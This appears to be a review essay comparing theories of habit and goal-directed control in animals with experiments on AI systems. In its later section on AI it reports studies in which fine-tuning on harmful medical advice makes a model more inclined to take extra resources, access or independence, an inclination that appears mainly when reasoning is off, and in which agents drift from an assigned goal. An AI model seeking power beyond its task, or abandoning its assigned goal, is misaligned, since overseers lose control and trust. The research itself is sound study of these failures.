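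*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* examined people choosing repeatedly among four keys for points. In the simplified form of the best computer-generated model, the latest reward completely replaced the chosen key's old value, while the other keys' values drifted toward the recent average. The latest reward should therefore encourage a person to repeat a choice, but earlier rewards should encourage switching because they remain only in the other keys' values. Cached values give no reason to expect this effect of earlier rewards, because every past reward for an action counts in that action's favor.

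These tasks give points immediately and involve few options, so they suit memory well. They are weaker evidence about a rat that presses a lever for weeks. Researchers also still use the older division. For example, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, studied whether people learn to shift between model-based and model-free control according to what the task demands. Such experiments can still show that people plan more in some conditions than in others, even if the choices that don't involve planning turn out to have several causes.

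### Habits inside a plan

Dezfouli and Balleine propose that habits are action sequences under goal-directed control. In their account, practice joins actions, such as pressing a lever and then going to the food tray, into a sequence that the animal can select as a unit. The goal-directed controller determines whether the sequence starts. Once it starts, the animal performs the steps without checking the consequences of each one.

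This suggests another explanation of people's choices in the two-step task. If a reward strengthens the whole sequence of key presses that led to it, a person will repeat the first press even after a rare move, just as a model-free learner would. But the second press should also follow automatically, even if the first has led to the other screen, where the same key selects something else. In 2013, Dezfouli and Balleine reported that people's choices and reaction times fitted this pattern. Cached values do not predict the automatic second press, because they are separate for each screen.

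*Hierarchical Action Control* describes related evidence from rats that performed two actions in alternation, each for its own food. The experimenters withheld all food until the rats stopped responding, then delivered one of the foods for free. The rats resumed the action that had normally come after that food. If the food had reminded them of the action that earned it, they should have resumed that one instead. Devaluing the free food did not change which action they resumed, but they performed that action less vigorously when its own food had been devalued. Habit seems to have selected the action, and knowledge of its outcome seems to have determined how vigorously the rats performed it, so here the two cooperated.

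Maisto, Friston and Pezzulo (2019), in *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference*, go further and use a single planner. Active inference is the theory that an animal chooses the plan it expects to bring about preferred outcomes and reduce its uncertainty. Their simulated rat ran through a maze with four possible food sites, and one site usually had food for many trials in a row. At first the rat evaluated every route. Once it was confident where the food was, it could reuse its stored evaluations and skip some or all of the planning.

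This saved computation as long as the food stayed where it was. When the food moved, the rat went back to planning only if it recognized that the situation had changed. Otherwise it kept taking the old route. The theory therefore predicts that a rat that falls ill in its home cage may not reconsider pressing the lever, because the lever looks the same as before. Changing the chamber just before the test should make the rat more likely to plan, and so to stop pressing.

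The lesion experiments are hard to explain with a single planner. Rats with prelimbic damage still learned to press, but their pressing was insensitive to devaluation from early in training. If habits are stored plans, animals that cannot plan should not acquire them. *Hierarchical Action Control* suggests that these rats may have planned badly, failing to retrieve what they knew, rather than fallen back on habit.

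The same rats are a problem for the view that habits come from repetition alone. Repetition strengthens whatever the animal already does, so something else must have led the damaged rats to press more than they groomed or sniffed. If they could not use knowledge of the outcome, they probably learned from reward in some other way. This is a reason to keep model-free learning in the theory, even if habits turn out to be something different.

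| Account | What practice stores | Distinctive prediction | What it changes in the three-controller theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values (2005) | How much reward the action has led to | Unrewarded repetition weakens a habit | Nothing |
| Repetition (Miller and colleagues) | How regularly the animal takes the action in that situation | Unrewarded repetition strengthens a habit | What the habitual controller learns |
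| Sequences (Dezfouli and Balleine) | Several actions as one unit | Starting a sequence brings on the later steps, even in the wrong place | How habit and planning interact |
| Stored plans (Maisto and colleagues) | The results of earlier planning | Noticing a change restores planning | Whether habit and planning are separate controllers |

In all four accounts, animals can choose an action by its consequences, so the goal-directed controller is the least disputed of the three. The behavioral definition of habit also remains in use, since each account is an attempt to explain why an action continues after its outcome has lost value.

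### A dopamine signal for actions

The term 1 − H(s, a) in the repetition rule is a prediction error for an action rather than a reward. If a mouse nearly always goes left at a certain sound, so that H is 0.9, going left produces an error of only 0.1. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, looked for such errors in the brain.

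Thirsty mice poked their noses into a central port, heard a burst of tones and had to go to the left or right port for water, depending on whether the tones were mostly high or mostly low. The researchers recorded dopamine in the ventral striatum and in the tail of the striatum, at the back. Dopamine in the ventral striatum responded strongly to reward. In the tail, it rose when a mouse turned toward the side opposite the recording site, and reward had little effect.

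Further results suggest that the tail signal was an action prediction error and not just a sign of movement. It shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in their speed and turning did not account for this. It was smaller when a mouse had just made the same choice for the same sound. When white noise replaced a familiar sound, the same turn produced a larger signal, as expected if the noise did not yet predict any action. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not reliably change the signal.

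To test whether the signal drives learning, Greenstreet and colleagues used light to release dopamine in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain while mice were choosing. This did not change the choice on that trial, but over the session the mice increasingly favored the opposite side when they heard the sounds. Releasing dopamine at the time of the outcome had no such effect. The mice did not seek out or avoid a place where they received the stimulation, so it was apparently neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

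In a computer model, a controller that learned only from action prediction errors never mastered the task, because it repeated its own random choices. A controller that learned from reward mastered it, and the two together learned faster. Control then passed from the reward-based controller to the other without any arbitrator, if the reward-based controller's learned preferences faded once rewards became predictable. Consistent with this sequence, silencing cells in the tail of the striatum in mice had no reliable effect early in training, but it disrupted choices more and more once the mice were right on over 65 percent of trials.

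These results favor the repetition account over the other three. A cached value should change with reward prediction errors, but this signal did not respond to reward and still strengthened the link between a sound and a movement. The main experiments did not include a devaluation test, however, so until someone runs one, the link between action prediction errors and habit depends largely on the model.

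The region is also separate from the dorsolateral striatum, where damage prevented rats from forming lever-pressing habits. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that movement-related dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum may be an action prediction error too, citing evidence that the signal's size varies with how predictable a movement is from the one before. If so, repetition could also build sequences, with each action serving as the situation for the next, and the first two alternatives to cached values would be partly compatible.

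Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum responds to threats, such as a puff of air, and have proposed that it signals errors in predicting danger. Greenstreet and colleagues saw responses to threats in the same mice. They suggest that separate groups of dopamine cells may carry the two signals, which further recordings could test.

They associate the reward-based controller in their model with goal-directed learning, but it learns from reward prediction errors and does not represent the consequences of actions, so by the behavioral definition its choices would be habitual too. The model therefore contains two ways to produce a habit and no planner. It supports adding a repetition process to the existing controllers more than replacing model-free learning.

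Dopamine also seems to signal a third kind of error, in predicting neutral cues. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine while rats learned that one neutral cue follows another, before either cue was associated with reward. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum tracked errors in predicting the cues. A map requires this kind of learning, so a burst of dopamine is no longer good evidence that an animal is updating a cached value.

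### Habits that begin as inborn responses

Most of this dispute does not concern the Pavlovian controller. Choosing between Tibetan characters involves no obvious inborn response, and the new accounts of habit don't explain why a pigeon first responds to a light that signals food by pecking it. But if repetition alone builds habits, the explanation of the pigeon's later pecks could change.

In the 2006 model, the instrumental controller always opposes the urge to peck under an omission rule, because pecking never earns food. If habits form by repetition, each peck would instead make the next one more likely, whatever had caused it, so a Pavlovian urge could start a habit that has never earned the bird food. The same could be true of the Brelands' pigs. Each time a pig rooted a coin, the habit would have grown stronger, which might help explain why the rooting took weeks to become serious.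 Pigeons that gradually stop pecking are harder to explain this way, unless goal-directed control or some other learned response interrupts the repetition.

An experiment could separate a Pavlovian urge to peck from a habit of pecking by giving two groups of pigeons the same pairings of light and grain. One group could peck the key, while a clear screen kept the other from reaching it. Then, with the screen blocking both groups, the experimenters would deliver grain equally often with and without the light until the light no longer predicted food. If pecking had been purely Pavlovian, both groups should peck about equally little after the screen was removed. If repetition had built a habit, the birds that had pecked before should peck more.

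## Whether AI systems trained with several signals show similar conflicts, 2025–2026

AI systems have a shorter and better documented history than animals, which come to an experiment with tendencies of uncertain origin. Developers often train one system on several signals in turn, for example by training it to imitate text and then rewarding it for correct answers, and researchers can work out what each stage favored. They can also copy the system and train the copies differently. If learning from several signals tends to produce competing controllers, AI systems trained this way are a good place to look for them.

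### What would count as a conflict

The animal experiments suggest four tests. An AI system passes an opposition test if two sources of its training favor opposite outputs in the same situation, as when pairing light with grain favors pecking but the omission rule favors holding back. It passes an omission test if the losing tendency persists even though it reduces reward and the system has had ample opportunity to learn that the alternative earns more. It passes a devaluation test if it keeps pursuing a goal that no longer applies. It passes a selective intervention test if a change removes one tendency but not the other, as damage to the prelimbic cortex removed goal-directed pressing but not habitual pressing.

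A wrong answer is not enough to show such a conflict in an AI system, because the system may not have learned the right one. Favoring different aims on different occasions is not enough either, because a mix can be the best response to changing rewards. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a population of copies of an agent that can either complete a task or observe a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80 percent of generations and good conduct in the other 20 percent, and only the copies that took the rewarded action reproduce. In the long run, the population grows fastest if 80 percent of the copies choose the task and 20 percent choose conduct.

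A single learned probability leads these copies to keep the rule on one occasion and break it on another, though an observer might suspect two controllers. This mixture also lowers each copy's reward. A copy that follows it succeeds 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of the time, while one that always chose the task would succeed 80 percent of the time. Inconsistent behavior that lowers reward can therefore come from one policy, meaning one learned way of choosing actions.

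### Agents with controllers built in

Some engineers have given agents separate controllers on purpose. In *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents*, Guidi, Shan and colleagues (2026) proposed adding Pavlovian learning to agents such as drones, because engineers had relied almost entirely on instrumental learning. In simulation, the agents adapted faster when radio cues could bias their movements.

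Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, describe a fuller version. Four agents search a grid of 24 by 36 squares for a radio transmitter. Gates, such as doorways, tend to lead to places with a better signal, and in some areas the agents lose GPS. Each agent scores its possible moves by

score = (1 − P) × Q_MF + P × Q_MB + β × g

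Q_MF is a cached value, and the agent updates Q_MB by replaying moves from a learned map. P is the weight on Q_MB. The last term is Pavlovian. V is the learned value of the agent's position, and g is +|V| for a step into a gate from a place with a poor signal, −|V| for a step into an area without GPS, and zero for other moves. The bonus has to differ between moves because a bonus shared by all moves would cancel out, as the average reward v did in the 2006 pigeon model.

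The weight P depends on how reliable each instrumental controller has been:

P = χ_MB / (χ_MB + χ_MF), where χ = n₀(n + 1) / (n − n₀)

Here n is the number of predictions a controller has made, and n₀ is the number that were about right. If the map-based controller was about right in 18 of 20 predictions and the model-free one in 10 of 20, their reliabilities are 189 and 21, so P is 0.9.

Over 1,200 practice missions, the whole system learned faster than standard reinforcement learning and spent less time in areas without GPS. Agents with only instrumental learning also learned to use the gates, but later and less consistently. How much of the gain came from a separate Pavlovian controller is less clear. The designers specified which cues were good and bad, and gave a reward of 8 for entering a gate and a penalty of 8 for entering an area without GPS. Both the Pavlovian and the instrumental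 parts learned from these amounts, so they would seldom disagree. The map-based controller is only partly goal-directed, because it stores its values and refreshes only two of them per real move. It would therefore be slow to respond if the transmitter lost its value.

Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, combined a habitual and a goal-directed controller, without a Pavlovian one, to make virtual people behave more naturally in simulated homes. The habitual controller draws on a collection of 571 everyday habits, each with a cue that triggers it. The goal-directed controller uses a language model to propose actions, predict their results and rate how well those results serve the current goal. An arbiter then selects the action with the highest

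U = w × Q + (1 − w) × H, where w = ρ(1 − F)

Q is the rating, H is the strength of the habit, ρ is the character's general preference for goal-directed control, and F rises with stress, fatigue and mental load. In an invented example, ρ is 0.6, the useful action has Q = 0.9 and H = 0, and the habitual action has Q = 0.3 and H = 0.6. When the character is relaxed (F = 0), the useful action scores 0.54 and the habitual one scores 0.42, so the character takes the useful action. At F = 0.5, the scores are 0.27 and 0.51, so the character takes the habitual action.

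A language model rated the naturalness of the virtual characters' behavior at 90 out of 100, compared with 64 for the best earlier system. When people compared the characters' behavior directly with real human behavior, they judged the virtual behavior more human-like in 43 to 46 percent of cases. The gain was in believability rather than efficiency, which was generally higher in characters with a stronger preference for goal-directed control.

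In both projects, the designers wrote the controllers and the arbitration rule into the program. Disagreement between the controllers is therefore intended, and we can learn little from it about whether a system built without these parts would develop them.

### Three signals for one language model

Most language models have no separate controllers of this kind. Developers train one large network in stages, and each later stage adjusts weights (the numbers that determine the network's output) from the previous stage.

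In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. This rewards likely continuations, whether or not they are true or useful. In a later stage, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its scores serve as rewards for the first model. A third signal comes from tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems, where a correct final answer receives a reward of 1 and any other answer receives 0. Developers may also fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. If the model is trained to imitate example answers, the signal is again text prediction.

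These signals do not always apply to the same part of the output. A model may write out its reasoning, z, before giving an answer, y, to a question, x. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, express the expected reward for a correct answer as the probability of giving it:

π(y | x) = Σ π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

The sum runs over every possible piece of reasoning, so any reasoning that leads to the right answer is equally good. Sullivan and Koller prove that imitating written examples sets a limit on how far the reasoning can drift from human language, but training on this reward alone does not.

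Text prediction and task reward conflict only if strange language also helps the model to answer. Some evidence suggests that it can. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason from task rewards, mixed English and Chinese, and a penalty for mixing them made its reasoning more readable but its answers worse. Sullivan and Koller also prove that allowing more drift always makes a higher reward possible, however much a developer already allows. They do not show how much higher, so the conflict could be negligible in a given task. A reward that ignores wording also opposes text prediction much less strongly than an omission rule opposes a Pavlovian response.

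### A key that stops working

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied how a later training signal acts on an earlier one. They wrote all the training text themselves, 9 million short games, so that they would know exactly what the earlier signal taught. Their main models were small networks with 10.7 million weights that learned only from these games.

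In one game, a locked chest blocks the way out of a room, and a key and a hammer lie beside it. The key normally works 80 percent of the time. In a few games the lock has changed, so the key never works and only the hammer opens the chest. A failed key looks the same in both cases. If the lock has changed in a fraction ν of games, the probability that it has changed after k failures is

π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^k)

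With ν = 0.05, π is 21 percent after one failure and 57 percent after two. On the last attempt, the hammer works with probability π and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − π), so switching to the hammer is better once π exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. The best player therefore tries the key twice and, if both attempts fail, uses the hammer.

The player in the training games instead switched to the hammer with probability π(k). The models learned to do the same, giving the hammer a probability of 22 percent after one failure and 56 percent after two. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then trained them by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for leaving the room in time. The probability fell to 10 percent after one failure and rose to 77 percent after two. For a lock that changed in 30 percent of games, where switching is better after a single failure, the probability after one failure rose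 from 67 to 84 percent. Reward therefore moved the models toward the better action in each case, even though the key had earned most of the rewards overall.

The result was different when the training games seldom showed a timely switch. If the hammer appeared in only 1 of 232 decisions after two failures, or less often, none of 90 training runs learned to use it, and the models became even less likely to try it. This looks like an old tendency defying a new reward, but the models had hardly ever experienced the alternative. The reinforcement learning method has a model make a group of attempts at the same problem, and it then makes the attempts that did better than the group's average more likely. A group teaches the model to use the hammer only if at least one attempt uses it and wins. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated how many such groups each run could expect. If q is the chance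 that one attempt succeeds with the hammer, a group of N attempts contains a success with probability

1 − (1 − q)^N

Suppose a run makes 102,400 attempts and q is 1 percent when the lock has changed, a figure invented for illustration. In groups of 4, the attempts cover 25,600 problems, about 1,280 of them with a changed lock, and should produce about 50 successful groups. In groups of 256, they cover only 400 problems, about 20 with a changed lock, and should produce about 18 successful groups. In the actual experiments, about 35 successful groups gave a run an even chance of learning to switch. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that no run had learned with the original amount.

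Lack of experience does not explain the pigeons' pecking so well, because the birds often held back and got grain. The key was also less of a losing response than a peck under an omission rule, since it still had a 34 percent chance of working after two failures. The experiment therefore passes the opposition test, because text prediction favored the key and reward favored the hammer, but it fails the omission test. (The models that did learn still gave the key 23 percent after two failures, and longer training would show whether that remainder lasts.)

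The models also seem to learn switching tools as one shared skill. The experiment had nine pairs of an obstacle and its usual tool. In 210 runs with a rare switch, the model learned to switch for none of the pairs in 138 runs, all of them in 53, and some of them in 19. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of using that tool rose by 93 percentage points.

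Larger models trained on ordinary text give less exact evidence. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that OLMo-3-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, switched less readily after a failure when the familiar rule was stronger, and that its later training made it switch more. They did not train it on their own games because it could not play whole games reliably. They also cite a finding that language models kept following familiar rules after experimenters changed the rules of the puzzle game Baba Is You. But in another study they cite, by Schmied and others, reinforcement learning made models less greedy when they chose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs.

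### The same weights with and without reasoning

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, came closer to a selective intervention. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions with written answers. The share of answers containing subtly harmful advice ranged from none to all across versions of the training set.

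Kaplan asked each model 30 non-medical questions, each worded six ways, about whether it would take more resources, access or independence than its task needed. Each model answered both with its reasoning switched on and with it off. Kaplan counted how often each version declined to take more than it needed and compared it with the version that had learned only correct advice.

| Share of harmful answers in training | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off |
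|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At 75 percent harmful answers, the model appeared unaffected as long as it reasoned first. Without reasoning, the same weights produced a 30-point drop. The pattern was similar for medical advice, where 2 percent of answers to new questions were harmful with reasoning and 42 percent without it.

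In a further experiment at the 75 percent level, just 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning reduced the drop from 21 points to 5. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with rows of dots or one repeated sentence, the drop shrank from 23 points to 15. This suggests that part of the effect came simply from having some text before the answer, but the difference was statistically reliable in only one of four comparisons.

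Hardwick and colleagues found something similar in people, who pressed the old key when they had to respond very quickly and the correct one when they had time. In both cases, removing a slower process exposed a response that it normally replaced. The model's training also meets the opposition test, because the original training favored declining and the harmful examples made the model decline less.

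Kaplan gives three possible explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so fine-tuning may have changed mainly how the model answers directly. Reasoning may instead let the model's earlier safety training override the new tendency. Or the effect may come partly from a ceiling, because reasoning raised even the comparison model's rate of declining from 84 to 97 percent, which left less room for differences. A ceiling could not conceal a 30-point drop, so it is at most part of the explanation. Only the second explanation describes a competition, since the first involves one network that has learned different things for different circumstances. Kaplan suggests adding reasoning to the fine-tuning examples. If the first explanation is right, the drop should then also appear with reasoning on.

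Measurements inside the network are inconclusive. Kaplan tracked an internal pattern associated with seeking power and found that with 75 percent harmful answers, it moved 71 percent as far as with 100 percent. But Kaplan took these measurements with reasoning switched off, so they do not show that the harmful tendency was active while the model reasoned. Fine-tuning on correct advice had also shifted the same pattern, by about twice as much as the additional shift from the harmful content, without making the model less likely to decline.

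Switching off reasoning is a weaker intervention than a lesion because it leaves the network intact and changes only the text the answer depends on. There was also no opposite manipulation that removed the harmful tendency and spared the rest. Kaplan's fine-tuning stored everything it taught in a small set of added weights. Deleting them would remove the tendency, but only by undoing all of that training. The lesions in rats were informative because rats without one form of control could still learn the task by using another.

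Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, found a different sign that earlier training persists. They described 18 models by 23 features of how they carry out everyday tasks, such as whether they ask the user questions before answering. A model fine-tuned on records of another model's work kept much of its original style. The researchers call these styles habits, but the comparison did not involve devaluation, so the word does not have its meaning from animal research. The result also does not meet the omission test unless the old style would survive further training, because resistance to a limited amount of training may just mean slow learning.

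### A temporary goal that has ended

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, ran an experiment that resembles a devaluation test. They had four language models manage a simulated investment fund whose stated goal was to reduce the carbon emissions of its holdings. The instructions told the model to maximize profit until the fund reached a certain size, then buy low-emission stocks and sell the others.

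The temporary phase lasted up to 64 rounds, and the researchers made sure that the model ended it with more than 95 percent of the portfolio in profitable, high-emission stocks. They then observed ten more rounds. Their main score, drift, was the share of the budget that the model put into low-emission stocks when it had pursued that goal from the start, minus the share it put there after the temporary phase. Shares of 80 and 60 percent would give a drift of 0.2. A second score measured the failure to sell the old stocks.

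Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 runs and only occasionally failed to sell the old ones. The other three models drifted more as the temporary phase grew longer, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Failing to sell was more common than buying the wrong stocks. All four models date from 2024, and Arike and colleagues advised against using the test to compare later ones. The results are therefore more useful for understanding how drift arises than for estimating how often it happens now.

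The effect of a longer temporary phase recalls the overtraining effect in rats, but these models did not learn during the game, since their weights stayed fixed. Instead, the text in front of them contained more and more examples of buying for profit. To test whether distance from the instructions alone caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one token repeated to the same length. The models mostly drifted much less. When the researchers instead replaced the model's earlier replies with meaningless sentences, more of these replies led to more failure in the final rounds, as if the model were copying its own past behavior. Models that drifted more in the original task also tended to fail more in this test, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

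Copying past actions regardless of their results resembles the value-free habits that Miller and colleagues proposed. But a rat that presses a lever for food it would refuse to eat still knows the food's value and fails to act on it. Arike and colleagues asked the models to state their goal at the end of the harder runs, in which messages also urged them to favor profit. The models that drifted most also stated the wrong goal most often, and GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. These models seem to have lost track of the goal, which is a simpler failure than acting against a goal they could still report.

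The experiment does not pass the opposition test, because both goals came from the same instructions. One observation suggests that training on human preferences plays a role. While designing the messages, Arike and colleagues found that models complied more readily with appeals to helpfulness, such as saying that higher profits would help pension funds, than with blunt demands for a change. They did not measure this effect separately.

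### Rewards that ignore the answer

One of the AI experiments takes its design from animal learning. In 1967 Seligman and Maier gave pairs of dogs the same electric shocks. One dog could end each shock by pressing a panel, but its partner, the "yoked" dog, had no control over them. Most yoked dogs later failed to learn to escape shocks, even when escape was possible.

Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, trained identical copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. Each copy repeatedly gave two answers in a row, each either A or B. One copy had a 90 percent chance of a reward for answering B and then A, and a 10 percent chance for any other pair. Its yoked twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies lost 0.2 whenever they answered B first. After 64 rounds of training, both learned a new task.

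The copies that had controlled their rewards learned the new task faster in all eight pairs, by an average of 4.0 percentage points of expected reward. The yoked copies learned about as fast as copies with no earlier reward learning. The difference therefore came more from the benefit of having control than from the harm of lacking it. In the dogs, by contrast, the yoked animals did worse than those that had never received shocks.

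The two copies had also practiced different answers, which could explain much of the difference. Schulz ruled this out in a second experiment by training both copies on the same prepared answers with the same number of rewards. One copy's rewards always came after B and then A, while the other's followed no rule. The first copy again learned a new task faster, in all 16 pairs.

This is good evidence that a history of control affects later learning in a network with no stress response, although it does not involve two controllers. Dorfman and Gershman had argued that people rely more on Pavlovian predictions when they lack control, but Schulz's copies had no Pavlovian response.

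The first experiment contains something close to an omission test, although Schulz did not present it as one. Before the yoking began, every copy had learned by imitation to answer B and then A. For the yoked copies, this answer carried a penalty of 0.2 and brought no gain. Across the eight pairs, they gave it in only 634 of 4,096 plays, and in 2,369 they answered A twice, which carried no penalty. The imitated response thus mostly disappeared under a fairly small penalty. Training on a second game may have sped this up, because each round also rehearsed an answer to that game that began with A. The imitation training was also brief, and a response learned from billions of words might last longer.

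### Competing tendencies or one network

No finding passes all four tests, and each experiment left at least one of them untried.

| Finding | Opposition | Omission | Devaluation | Selective intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key or hammer (Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues) | Yes | No, more experience usually changed the response | Not tested | Not tested |
| Harmful advice and reasoning (Kaplan) | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | Partly, by changing the text before the answer |
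| Working style after fine-tuning (Song and colleagues) | Yes | Unclear, perhaps too little training | Not tested | Not tested |
| Temporary goal (Arike and colleagues) | No | Not tested | Partly, in three of four models | Not tested |
| Yoked rewards (Schulz) | Yes, for the yoked copies | No, the response faded | Not tested | Not tested |

Kaplan's model is the best evidence for distinct tendencies because, with the same weights, it showed a response strongly under one condition and barely at all under another. Someone who had tested the model only with reasoning would have concluded that the harmful training had no effect. Similarly, someone who tested overtrained rats only with an intact infralimbic cortex might conclude that the rats no longer knew what the lever produced.

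Alternatively, one network may have learned a single, complicated rule for turning text into more text. Reasoning and a record of earlier trades are both part of the text, so changing either should change the output. This explanation is simpler, and it covers both Arike and colleagues' results and Kaplan's. It also fits the sudden learning of all nine rules in the hammer game. However, it can accommodate almost any result, since any difference in behavior follows some difference in the text. The idea of competing tendencies makes riskier predictions and deserves more credit if they succeed, but researchers have hardly tested them.

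Even a response that persisted indefinitely under a penalty might not need a second controller. Some developers subtract a penalty from the reward when a model moves away from its starting behavior, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues included this in one variant of their training. If π₀ is the probability of an action at the start, r its reward and c the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

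π₀ × e^(r/c)

Suppose a model initially gives a familiar answer 90 percent of the time, and that answer earns a reward of 0 while the alternative earns 1. With c = 1, the best policy still gives the familiar answer 77 percent of the time, however long training lasts. With c = 0.1, it almost never does. The constant c has an effect similar to that of the Pavlovian weight ω, but it is part of a single learning rule for a single policy.

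Language models also differ from animals in ways that no test score would remove. Lesions could separate goal-directed action from habit in rats because the two depend on partly different brain areas. In a language model, successive stages of training usually change the same weights, so the tendencies they favor may have no separate location to damage. A language model also has no inborn behaviors. Chicks that had never fed themselves pecked at a signal for food, whereas a language model's strongest tendencies before any reward, such as continuing a phrase in the usual way, are learned from text. Finally, nobody has identified an arbiter in a language model. Shan and colleagues and Bao and colleagues wrote one into their agents, and brain scans have suggested candidates in people, but a language model's output could reflect several influences without any part of the network comparing them.

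Researchers could test devaluation better by rewarding a model for collecting two resources through different actions, with one action trained much more than the other. They could then tell the model in its instructions that one resource is now worthless, and count its actions without giving further reward. Comparing the actions for the two resources, as the 1981 experiment did with two kinds of pellet, would distinguish a specific effect of devaluation from a general drop in activity. A model with a habit should continue to collect the worthless resource even while its answers correctly describe that resource as worthless.

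For omission, the 2006 pigeon model suggests a way to distinguish a Pavlovian urge, which grows with the food the bird expects, from a pull toward earlier behavior. A simulated bird with ω = 0.5 and µ = 5 pecks on 31 percent of trials. If every trial also brings half a portion of free food, the difference in reward between pecking and withholding stays the same, but the bird expects more food when the key lights up and pecks on 50 percent of trials. In the formula with the constant c, an equal bonus for every action cancels out. Researchers could add such a bonus to a language model's rewards whenever a particular signal appears in the text. If the penalized response then became more frequent, the model would have something like a Pavlovian controller that nobody had built in.
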